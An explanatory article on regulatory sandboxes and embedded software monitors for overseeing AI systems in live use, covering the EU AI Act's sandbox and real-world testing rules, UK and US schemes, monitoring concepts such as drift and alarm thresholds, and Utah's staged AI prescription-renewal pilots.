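# Regulatory sandboxes and embedded monitors for following AI systems in live use

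## What regulatory sandboxes and embedded monitors are

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, on terms the regulator and the firm agree on beforehand. An embedded monitor is software inside an application that records and checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or use while the system runs. Financial regulators devised the sandbox so that firms could try new products on a few customers. Engineers had long built monitors to detect when a running service was failing. Both are now used to follow live AI systems.

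Regulatory sandboxes and embedded monitors are needed because an AI system can pass all its pre-release tests and still go wrong in live use, such as in a hospital or a bank. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use, and that an AI system can give different outputs to the same input.

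### From drug trials to AI

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the sandbox to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials for new drugs. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, turned the idea into a scheme. The scheme's founding document, *Regulatory sandbox* (FCA, 2015), defines a "safe space" for testing new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". In one of its examples, a firm would offer its algorithm's investment advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through, so that they could stop bad recommendations. The firm would learn how customers used the platform and how the algorithm compared with human judgement.

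The scheme opened in June 2016, with two six-month test periods a year. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), each firm had a case officer and an exit plan for closing the test early with minimal harm to customers, and most start-ups worked under a restricted licence that capped their volume of business. Of 146 applicants in the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 began testing.

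Many of the FCA's measures of success were commercial. About 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in the first round were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40 percent had attracted investment. The FCA set up the sandbox to promote competition, so although the model included safeguards for customers, it had few ways to measure how a product fails. A regulator who wants to use a sandbox to find faults has to add those measurements.

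Other countries copied the scheme quickly. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain were among the first, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) listed 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions as of November 2020. Sandboxes for AI are more complicated because no single regulator is responsible for AI in the way that a financial regulator is responsible for banks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argued in a 2023 policy paper that AI falls under so many areas of law that several authorities have to coordinate. The European Union's AI Act obliges every member state to set up an AI sandbox. The new deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release, *Artificial Intelligence*.

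*AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), by the think tank Datasphere Initiative, gives the latest worldwide count of 263 sandboxes in 93 countries. Of these, 90 are AI sandboxes, in 39 countries. The count is generous because it includes schemes that test AI alongside other technologies and some that do not call themselves sandboxes. Its earliest AI entry is a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015.

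To a programmer, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment where code can run without affecting anything outside it, and it needs no regulator or customers. For AI, Buscemi and colleagues distinguish regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm works with the authority on what the law requires of its system, from technical sandboxes, which are places to experiment and measure outside the formal legal framework. Of the 90 schemes the Datasphere Initiative lists, 49 are regulatory, 23 provide data, software or infrastructure for testing, and 18 combine the two. A regulatory sandbox may offer little more than legal guidance and document review. It provides evidence of how a system behaves in live use only if it includes real-world testing, which means a trial on actual users or cases before the system goes on the market.

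### What a monitor does

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, defines monitoring as collecting and analysing data from a running system to determine whether it still operates as expected. Ordinary software monitors measure whether a service is up, how fast it answers and how often it returns an error. An AI system can do well on all these measures while its answers get worse. Engineers call this a silent failure because nothing crashes and no error message appears.

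The team defines "as expected" by choosing quantities to measure, a baseline to compare them with and a range it will accept. The baseline might be the system's record during a period when people had checked its work. The software collects the data, compares it with the baseline and notifies someone when a value leaves the range. People still do most of the work of setting up the monitor, finding the cause of a problem and fixing it.

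Monitoring tools are less proven than the number of products on sale suggests. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had evaluated monitoring in live production. The evaluations were thus mostly controlled tests, even though the case for monitors rests on the limits of such tests. Evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where much of it comes from vendors' own claims. Practitioners also disagree about what to measure. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

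### A hospital example

A hypothetical tool listens to a hospital consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The company that develops the tool is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Before release, the provider runs the tool on several hundred recorded consultations and asks clinicians to grade the drafts, and the grades are good.

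A six-month trial in two of the hospital's clinics, supervised by a regulator, can reveal things that recordings cannot. Tired doctors may sign drafts without reading them late in the day. A wrong dose in a note matters more if the pharmacy acts on it within the hour than if a colleague rereads it first. The trial gives the regulator access to this information on terms that bind the firm. It also has an end date, when somebody must decide whether to keep the tool.

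The monitor adds a running record of each draft, each correction and the version of the model that wrote the draft. Suppose the hospital changes its record template two months after the trial closes, and the drafts begin to leave the allergy field blank. The test and the trial could not have caught this because the template had not yet changed. Such changes are routine. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists updates to the model, its instructions or its tools, new templates in the records it reads, and a shifting mix of patients. Both organisations are responsible for catching these changes. In the scheme of *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), the developer tracks drift and stability while the hospital checks that the tool is safe in its clinical workflow. The provider's legal duty to collect and analyse evidence after release is called post-market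 monitoring, or post-market surveillance in UK device law.

The sandbox provides access, terms and an end date, while the monitor provides data and can keep running after the trial closes. But the monitor has to start early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that facts about failures, operating conditions and the amount of use may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the beginning. If the hospital hears of ten bad notes but never logged how many the tool drafted, it cannot tell whether those ten were out of a hundred or fifty thousand.

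### Ground truth, drift and alarms

Knowing that a note is wrong requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome used to judge an output. For a loan decision, it is whether the borrower repaid, which can take years to learn. For the note, it is what the doctor and patient said and did, and finding that out means paying a clinician to go through the recording. A missing allergy may be discovered months later in an emergency, or never. Because ground truth arrives late or not at all, monitors rely on substitutes, such as how heavily doctors edit the drafts. These can mislead, since doctors may edit less because the drafts have improved or because they have stopped reading them.

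Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, in its outputs or in its accuracy. For example, a new clinic for elderly patients changes the inputs, while longer drafts are a change in the outputs. Neither proves that accuracy has fallen, as Naveed and colleagues stress for shifts in outputs. Concept drift, in which the relationship between the input and the right answer changes, is harder to spot. If the hospital adopts new rules on what a note must contain, the same consultation calls for a different note, but the change isn't visible in the incoming data. Scope drift is a separate problem in which the system's behaviour moves outside its approved purpose, as when the note-writer starts to suggest diagnoses.

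An alarm threshold is the value of a monitored quantity at which someone must look or act. Suppose clinicians check 100 randomly chosen notes a week, and normally 4 percent contain a serious error. The weekly count varies by chance, so a threshold of 8 errors will produce a false alarm, an alert when nothing harmful has happened or changed, about once every 21 weeks. If the true error rate doubles to 8 percent, the same threshold produces an alert after about two weeks on average. This wait is the detection delay. Raising the threshold to 12 errors reduces false alarms to one in nearly thirty years but lengthens the detection delay to almost ten weeks. In a hospital that drafts 1,000 notes a week, the doubled error rate would then produce roughly 390 extra faulty notes before an alert, instead of 70. Moving the threshold improves one measure and worsens the other, so to reduce both false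 alarms and delay, the hospital has to check more notes or find a better thing to measure.

Shadow mode means running a system, or a new version of one, on live data without letting its output affect anyone. The hospital could run an updated note-writer on every consultation for a month and store the drafts where doctors can't see them. This would test the update on real inputs without putting a wrong note in anyone's record, but it wouldn't show what doctors do with the drafts.

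### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that laws and standards conflate "oversight" and "control." They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for what happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and "supervision" for both. They class an anomaly alert as oversight because it prevents harm only if the person who receives it has a control to use, such as a way to switch the tool off.

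By that division a regulatory sandbox is mainly oversight, since an authority watches from outside and draws conclusions, but its terms contain controls. The cap on business volume is one, and so is the adviser who reviews the algorithm's advice before money moves. A monitor that logs and alerts is oversight too. If the same software holds back any draft with a blank allergy field until a doctor fills it in, that part of it is a control. (Manheim and Homewood also list "sandboxes" among technical controls, beside programmed constraints and rule-based limits, where the word evidently has the programmer's meaning.)

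The classification depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as a machine plus an overseer, or as one system with a control inside it, and the doctor who signs the note fits either description. The label probably matters less than whether the doctor can recognise an error and has time to act on it. Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If checks cover half the notes, catch 60 percent of the errors in them, and lead to a timely correction in 80 percent of those cases, the checks fix 24 percent of all errors. Manheim and Homewood add that no available method will be enough for some systems, so a provider who says that a human is in the loop still needs to argue that this is enough for the risk.

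### What a supervisor has to settle

Anyone who runs such supervision, or has to judge it, meets roughly these questions in this order:

1. What may the firm do during the trial, to whom, and who is liable if it goes wrong?
2. How many people should the system reach at first, and what must be true before it reaches more?
3. What should the monitor record, and who may read it? Under embedded supervision, a regulator reads compliance directly from the system's own data instead of waiting for reports.
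4. Which changes in data or accuracy would matter, and would they show up for each group of patients or only in the average?
5. What if the output is free text with no single right answer? An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, is one option, and then someone has to check the judge.
6. Do the doctors still catch errors, or has automation bias set in, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly?
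7. Where should the alarm threshold sit, who responds, and which updates may the provider make without a fresh approval? A predetermined change control plan lists those updates in advance, with the tests that each must pass.
8. What has supervision of this kind caught so far, what has it missed, and what did it cost?

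## Agreeing the legal terms of a supervised trial

Before a trial starts, the firm and the regulator agree terms that determine much of what it can reveal. The terms cover who may enter, whether the regulator waives rules or only explains them, and whether real users take part. They also cover what the firm must report, who pays for damage, who can stop the trial and what the firm receives at the end. Articles 57 to 61 of the EU's AI Act are a good worked example because they address all these points in binding law.

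### The European rules as they now stand

EU lawmakers amended these articles in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the deadline for the compulsory national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A state can meet the deadline with its own sandbox or one it shares with other states. On 10 November 2026, the Commission adopted common rules for running the sandboxes, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian website that tracks EU law, reproduces the recitals, in which the Commission explains the rules.

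The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, to open a sandbox at EU level. This sandbox can admit only systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The first group excludes products under EU safety law, including medical devices, so the maker of a diagnostic device would normally apply to a national sandbox, even if it had trained the underlying model itself.

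Many of the rules that firms will want explained do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines as AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and a firm starts a year-long trial of a medical device that day, the trial will end just as the rules for the device begin to apply.

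### Who may enter

Any provider or prospective provider that falls under the Act may apply. Article 58 also allows joint applications with deployers, so the developer of the note-writing tool and the hospital that uses it could apply together. The authority has three months to decide. According to the implementing regulation's recitals, it should consider how hard the project's legal and practical problems are, how much regulators could learn from it, its public benefit, its maturity and its novelty. It may also limit the number of participants to what its staff can handle. The authority must give reasons for its decision, and a rejected applicant can appeal.

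Small and medium-sized firms with an office in the EU have priority and pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs that the authority must announce in advance. Other firms may have to pay what the services actually cost.

These criteria favour projects that raise legal doubts, which aren't always the projects most likely to go wrong. A note-writing tool with a clear legal status but erratic drafts might rank below a reliable tool that fits no existing legal category. Participation is also voluntary, and a firm that suspects its product is faulty has little reason to volunteer. A regulator can learn a lot about the systems in its sandbox, but it shouldn't treat them as representative of the market.

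### Waiving rules or explaining them

In an AI Act sandbox, the authority's main role under Article 57 is to give guidance on what the Act requires. It also supervises the work and helps to identify risks, but it has no general power to waive the Act's requirements.

Guidance is more useful than usual now because the technical standards are late. A firm that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. Until the others are published, a firm in a sandbox can at least ask the authority how it interprets the law.

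Article 59 allows a firm in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, which data protection law normally restricts. The firm may use the data only to develop, train and test an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as healthcare, transport safety or the environment, and only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. The firm must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment, log how it uses them and delete them at the end.

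The reuse must also not lead to decisions that affect the people the data are about. The firm could therefore use old recordings of consultations to train the note-writer, or to test it if nobody acts on the drafts. It couldn't use them under Article 59 to produce notes for those patients' treatment. Once the drafts start to influence care, the trial needs another legal basis and the safeguards for real-world testing.

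Member states can loosen rules outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, including those unrelated to AI. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The Council asks member states to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and the route to market after the test. It also asks for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for agreements that divide responsibility between authorities when a trial crosses a border.

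The recommendation isn't binding, so it can't grant exemptions. For instance, a firm that wanted to test a delivery robot on public pavements might need guidance on the AI Act from an AI sandbox and a separate exemption under national traffic law. The implementing regulation allows both schemes to run at the same time.

### Real users, consent and reversal

Real-world testing is optional in an AI Act sandbox. Before the Omnibus, a firm could have one document for the sandbox and another for the real-world test, but now the sandbox plan must incorporate the real-world testing plan. The sandbox plan is the trial's main contract. It covers the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work, according to the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*.

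A provider can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox, under Article 60. This route originally covered only the listed uses, but the Omnibus extended it to products such as medical devices, where the existing rules on clinical investigations still apply. The provider sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out. So a test can sometimes begin without any official having read the plan closely. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

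If the note-writer also suggests diagnoses and this makes it a high-risk medical device, Article 61 requires the patient's informed consent before the test. The provider must explain the test's purpose, expected length and any inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. The patient receives a copy of the dated consent and the provider's contact details. The patient can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can demand that the provider delete their personal data.

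Consent protects patients, but it can distort the results. If 200 of 1,000 patients refuse, and most of those who refuse are over 75, the trial will include few of the voices that may be hardest for the tool to transcribe. The measured error rate could then be lower than the rate the hospital sees later. The plan should at least require a count of refusals by age group, which takes very little work.

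Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. A doctor can delete a bad draft note, but deleting it after the pharmacy has acted on a wrong dose doesn't reverse the error. The hospital could hold every prescription until a second clinician has checked it. That would make the trial safer but less like ordinary use, so the results would be a weaker guide to what happens once the second check is removed.

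For cars, aircraft and some other products under their own safety laws, the Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states set up frameworks for real-world testing. Those frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them consent and qualified human oversight, but they can leave out the condition on reversal, probably because nobody can undo a car's late braking. Consent is also hard to apply. Passengers can sign a form, but pedestrians who cross in front of the car have not agreed to the test, and it is unclear whether they count as participants.

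Article 76 of the Act allows authorities to relax two of Article 60's conditions for tests that they supervise in a sandbox: the time limit, and the special protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A sandbox is therefore not always the stricter setting. The lawmakers presumably expected closer supervision to make up for the relaxed conditions, but whether it does depends on what the authority writes into the plan.

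### What the firm reports, and who gets to read it

At the end of the trial, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what it learned. In a real-world test under Article 60, the provider must report serious incidents and tell the authority if it suspends or ends the test. The Act leaves most other measurements to the plan. If the regulator wants to know how many notes the tool drafted, how many the doctors changed and which version of the model wrote them, it has to ask for that information at the start.

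Access to the results is limited, despite the talk of shared learning. Under Article 57 (amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), the Commission and the board of national AI regulators may read an exit report only if the provider agrees. Publishing the report requires explicit agreement from both the provider and the authority, so a firm whose product failed can keep the details private.

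Each authority must publish an annual report, or an abstract of it, and the full report must cover incidents and lessons learned. This gives outsiders some information, but another hospital may not be able to learn from a summary of many projects which tool left allergies out of its notes. Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold source code or prices, but a much weaker reason to withhold an error rate. An authority that cares about learning could make publishing basic safety results a condition of entry, since it has leverage over the firm before admitting it.

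### Damage and fines

The provider stays liable under ordinary law for damage to third parties. If a wrong dose in a drafted note injures a patient, the patient can claim compensation as if there had been no sandbox.

The authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for infringing the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Without this protection, a firm that showed a regulator a problem would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, the Act's maximum for breaches of most high-risk obligations.

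The protection has gaps that the parties should discuss before they sign:

- It extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. If the data protection authority never joined the trial, it can still impose a fine.
- The sentence that lifts the fines mentions only "prospective providers", while the sentence on liability also covers existing providers. A company that tests a new version of a product already on sale would want written confirmation that the protection applies to it.
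- Neither sentence mentions deployers. The hospital needs its own agreement with the provider on who pays if a patient sues them both.

Continuing liability is also a limited safeguard, because it deters a firm only to the extent that someone notices the harm and can trace it to the system. A patient may never learn that a drafting tool left an allergy out of their record. The checks in the plan protect people from such errors better than the right to sue does.

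### Who can stop the trial

Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges during development and testing must lead to "adequate mitigation". The national authority can suspend the testing or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office. The wording is ambiguous about whether the absence of effective mitigation is a condition for any suspension or only for suspending the firm's participation. Authorities must also use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation. A firm that wanted to continue could use both points to contest a suspension.

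The plan can reduce the room for argument. For the note-writer, the parties could agree that the tool pauses if clinicians find eight serious errors in a week's sample of 100 notes, and that only the authority can restart it. They should also name a person at the hospital who can switch the tool off at night without asking the provider. Article 57 doesn't give the hospital this power, so the contract must. In a real-world test under Article 60, the provider must respond to a serious incident by fixing the problem immediately, suspending the test until it is fixed, or ending the test. The provider must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly.

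### What the firm leaves with

The firm receives the exit report and, if it asks, written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Neither document is an approval, and according to the recitals of the implementing regulation, taking part in a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act.

The documents still help, because market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify certain products) must take them "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. The Commission also wants authorities across the EU to recognise each other's results. But an exit report describes the version used in the trial, in the clinics that took part, so if the provider later replaces the underlying model, a notified body has good reason to give the report less weight.

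### The same choices in Britain and the United States

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. The agency looks for products that are new, could benefit patients and the National Health Service, and raise a regulatory problem that is ready for testing. One of the first candidates, from Newton's Tree, was a service for monitoring AI tools in hospitals.

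The Airlock can use three settings. In simulated tests, experts work through a scenario together. In virtual tests, the developer runs the system on data without affecting patients. In real-world tests, the system is used where care happens. Simulated and virtual tests suit questions that have to be settled before any patient is involved, such as what evidence would show that a tool invents facts, but they can't show whether a tired doctor reads the draft. The MHRA doesn't treat the Airlock as a route to market, so the developer still has to meet the usual requirements for a medical device.

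AI Live Testing, which the FCA proposed in April 2025, is for financial firms whose AI is nearly ready for customers or already in limited use. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first to join. The FCA's staff discuss with each firm how to test the system and what to measure as it goes live. Existing rules on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibility still apply, and the FCA does not certify the system at the end. These terms are formally stricter than those of the FCA's original sandbox, in which it could waive or modify some of its own rules and promise in advance not to take enforcement action.

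The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, is a much bigger departure. It would let a company ask for a waiver or modification of a federal rule that hinders its AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme and could overrule an agency that refused a request. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to consider each request. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. Utah already makes similar agreements at state level. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

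| Choice | EU AI Act sandbox | AI Airlock | AI Live Testing | SANDBOX Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Providers, with priority for small firms | Makers of novel AI medical devices | Financial firms close to live use | Companies that want relief from a federal rule |
| Rules | Authority explains them; no fines for good-faith participants | MHRA explains them | FCA explains them | Government waives or modifies them |
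| Real users | Optional | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Main output | Exit report | Findings on a regulatory problem | Feedback on testing and live use | Evidence on whether the rule is needed |
| Damage | Provider stays liable | Ordinary law applies | Ordinary law applies | State injury law still applies |
| Who can stop it | National authority | MHRA, under device law | FCA, under its usual powers | Government, by withdrawing the waiver |
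| Legal position afterwards | No presumption of compliance | No approval | No approval | Rule applies again unless the waiver is renewed or the rule changes |

### Will firms choose the laxest sandbox?

Ahern, who traced sandboxes back to clinical trials, warns that firms will shop around the EU for the most lenient national sandbox. EPRS's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises the same concern, noting that some authorities will have more staff and money than others, so the sandboxes could differ in practice even under identical law. A small authority that wants to attract companies might also ask fewer questions.

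The Commission addresses this through the implementing regulation, which requires authorities to use common selection criteria and templates. They may adjust these only where a project's needs strictly require it. The rules apply to every sandbox under the Act, including any that the AI Office opens. A firm also has limited reason to look for a lenient regulator if it stays liable for damage and receives no approval at the end.

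This answer deals well with differences in paperwork, but less well with differences in scrutiny. Two authorities can use the same template while one sends engineers to examine the logs and the other reads the firm's summary. The recitals only encourage authorities to offer testing facilities or refer firms to them. Mutual recognition makes uneven scrutiny more serious, because a report from a weak sandbox would count in all the other countries.

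Ahern's warning is most serious for systems whose providers assess their own compliance, as they do for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. An exit report from an undemanding sandbox might be the only outside review these systems get before launch. By contrast, when a notified body has to certify a medical device, a second organisation examines the evidence.

There is little evidence yet on whether firms will behave this way. Authorities must report annually, starting one year after their sandbox opens, so one that opens on the deadline won't have to report until August 2028. If the reports included how often each authority rejected applicants, demanded changes or suspended tests, it would be fairly easy to see whether firms were favouring the authorities that did so least.

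### Are waivers just deregulation?

Critics of the SANDBOX Act think it would remove protections in the name of experimentation. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would make public safety optional. Customers of a company with a waiver would lose the protection of a rule that Congress or an agency had thought necessary, and the White House could grant the waiver over the objections of the agency that knows the subject best.

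Supporters reply that many federal rules predate modern AI, and that lawmakers should find out what a rule does before they keep it or write a new one. This argument has some merit, because an EU-style sandbox can show how hard it is to comply with a requirement but not what would happen without it, since everyone in the trial still has to meet it. If a rule requires a human to review every decision, only a trial that relaxes the rule can measure how many errors the reviewer was catching.

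That argument supports a waiver designed as an experiment. Someone would have to record the error rate before the waiver, keep a comparison group under the old rule and decide in advance what result would end the trial. Without those steps, the main evidence after two years would be the company's satisfaction with the waiver and the absence of reported disasters. A ten-year waiver is also hard to describe as a trial, because by the end the company will have built its business around the exemption and its competitors will have asked for the same one.

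The European approach is open to a milder form of the same criticism. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the Commission's proposal for the Council recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and considers this a strength because it could support a shared European culture of innovation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the AI Act's built-in experimentation makes the regulatory environment less stable. The Commission also prepared no impact assessment for its proposal, according to a Dutch government briefing, 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), even though sandboxes are supposed to supply evidence for better rules.

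The stronger objection to waivers concerns the people exposed to them. Participants in a real-world test under Articles 60 and 61 normally have to agree first, and they can leave the test and ask for a decision to be reversed. A waiver could carry the same conditions, which would barely weaken the case for learning before legislating.

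## Moving a system into live use in stages

Once a firm and a regulator have agreed terms, they must decide how much the system may do before anyone knows how well it works. The usual approach has four stages. The system first runs in shadow mode, where its output affects nobody. Then a person must approve each output before it takes effect. Next, the system acts alone and a person reviews each decision afterwards. Finally, reviewers check only a sample. Utah has written the last three stages into its agreements with companies whose AI prescribes medicines.

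### What each stage can reveal

Suppose a tool decides whether to renew a patient's blood pressure tablets. In shadow mode, it processes the same requests as the clinic's doctors, who decide without seeing its answers. Their decisions provide an independent comparison that is hard to get later. Researchers have also tested a note-writing tool this way. Patients face almost no new risk, apart from another company handling their data. But the tool can't ask them follow-up questions, and nobody learns how patients or pharmacists respond to it. Before the tool moves to the next stage, a clinician should examine every disagreement, because some will be the doctor's mistake. Requests that the tool approved but the doctors refused should be counted separately.

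In the stage where a doctor approves every output, real patients use the tool, so the clinic can see whether they describe their symptoms accurately and whether the tool passes difficult cases to a human. Patients' safety now depends on the doctor, who sees the tool's recommendation before deciding and may accept it without enough scrutiny, especially after hundreds of correct ones. The rate at which the doctor agrees with the tool will therefore tend to overstate the tool's accuracy. A good pass mark would limit harmful errors, counted separately from differences of preference, and require a second doctor to decide some cases without seeing the tool's answer.

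Review after the fact is the first stage in which the tool's errors reach patients unchecked. If 1 percent of renewals are harmful, about ten of the first 1,000 patients will get a harmful renewal, and the reviewer has to find those patients before they take many of the tablets. The pass mark should therefore include the time from error to correction as well as the number of errors.

Sampling takes little enough reviewer time to continue for years, so it can pick up later changes, but reviewers never see most errors. If the tool handles 1,000 renewals a month and reviewers read 5 percent, an error among the other 950 is found only if a patient or pharmacist notices it. The sample must be random to give a fair estimate of the error rate, and reviewers can add extra checks on risky drugs. Because this is the last stage, it needs a rule for going back to full review.

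### Utah's AI office

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office can grant "regulatory mitigation", which means adjusting or setting aside a state rule for one company's product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of a year each. Companies report monthly, and the office must audit them while the agreement is in force.

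The office has approved three pilots in which AI renews existing prescriptions, run by Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI. In two others, the AI assesses new patients, for acne in Nolla Health's pilot and for pelvic floor therapy in Expect Fitness's. The office says pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark doesn't move to the next stage.

### The pilot for renewing prescriptions

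*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic's AI health assistant. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The AI may renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. The original list of drugs it may renew has more than 170 entries, mostly for chronic conditions, and excludes controlled substances.

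A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. An LLM judge reviews every conversation.

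The agreement set out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to a human.

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass marks. Phase one has three benchmarks: how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often the doctor agrees with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's computer. Only the second measures whether the AI's decisions were right, and it can mislead. If doctors would refuse 10 of 250 requests, a tool that approved all 250 would agree with them 96 percent of the time while missing every dangerous case. It helps that Doctronic's monthly reports must give separate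 agreement rates for approvals and denials. But the pass marks should also include a minimum share of the doctors' refusals that the AI must catch.

The office later made the first gate stricter. According to its FAQ, the threshold used to be 250 prescriptions in total and is now 250 within each medication group, with the office's approval still required. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

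The waiver is broader than the FAQ suggests. The licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. That promise is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance to patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians "are untouched". Patients can still sue, and companies must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

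The pilot began operating in January 2026, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. About three months later, the office posted results on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The pilot was still in phase one, and the office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits from round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

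Because a doctor had to authorise every request, these results reflect the combination of AI and doctor more than the AI alone. The number of disagreements at each level of risk, divided by the number of requests, would be more useful, but the page lists the risk levels without those counts.

### The Medical Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the AI would eventually authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that they also complained that the state should have consulted them. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, they argued that people with medical backgrounds must review such proposals before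 they start, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden this duty.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes. The officials denied any financial interest in the result. They argued that the pilot was already operating safely "at the standard of care" because a doctor was reviewing every refill. They offered to review the data, including agreement rates, with the board, and said the board should have acted through a public meeting.

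The reply is a fair defence of phase one, but the objection was mainly about what comes afterwards. The doctor's approval protects patients only until the AI starts acting alone, and the reply included no numerical threshold that the AI would have to meet first. The board got some of what it wanted on consultation. It now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly to discuss proposals, and outside evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals.

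### The acne pilot

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because no doctor has diagnosed the patient beforehand. Adults submit facial images and answer structured questions, and the AI chooses a treatment from a preapproved list. It can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

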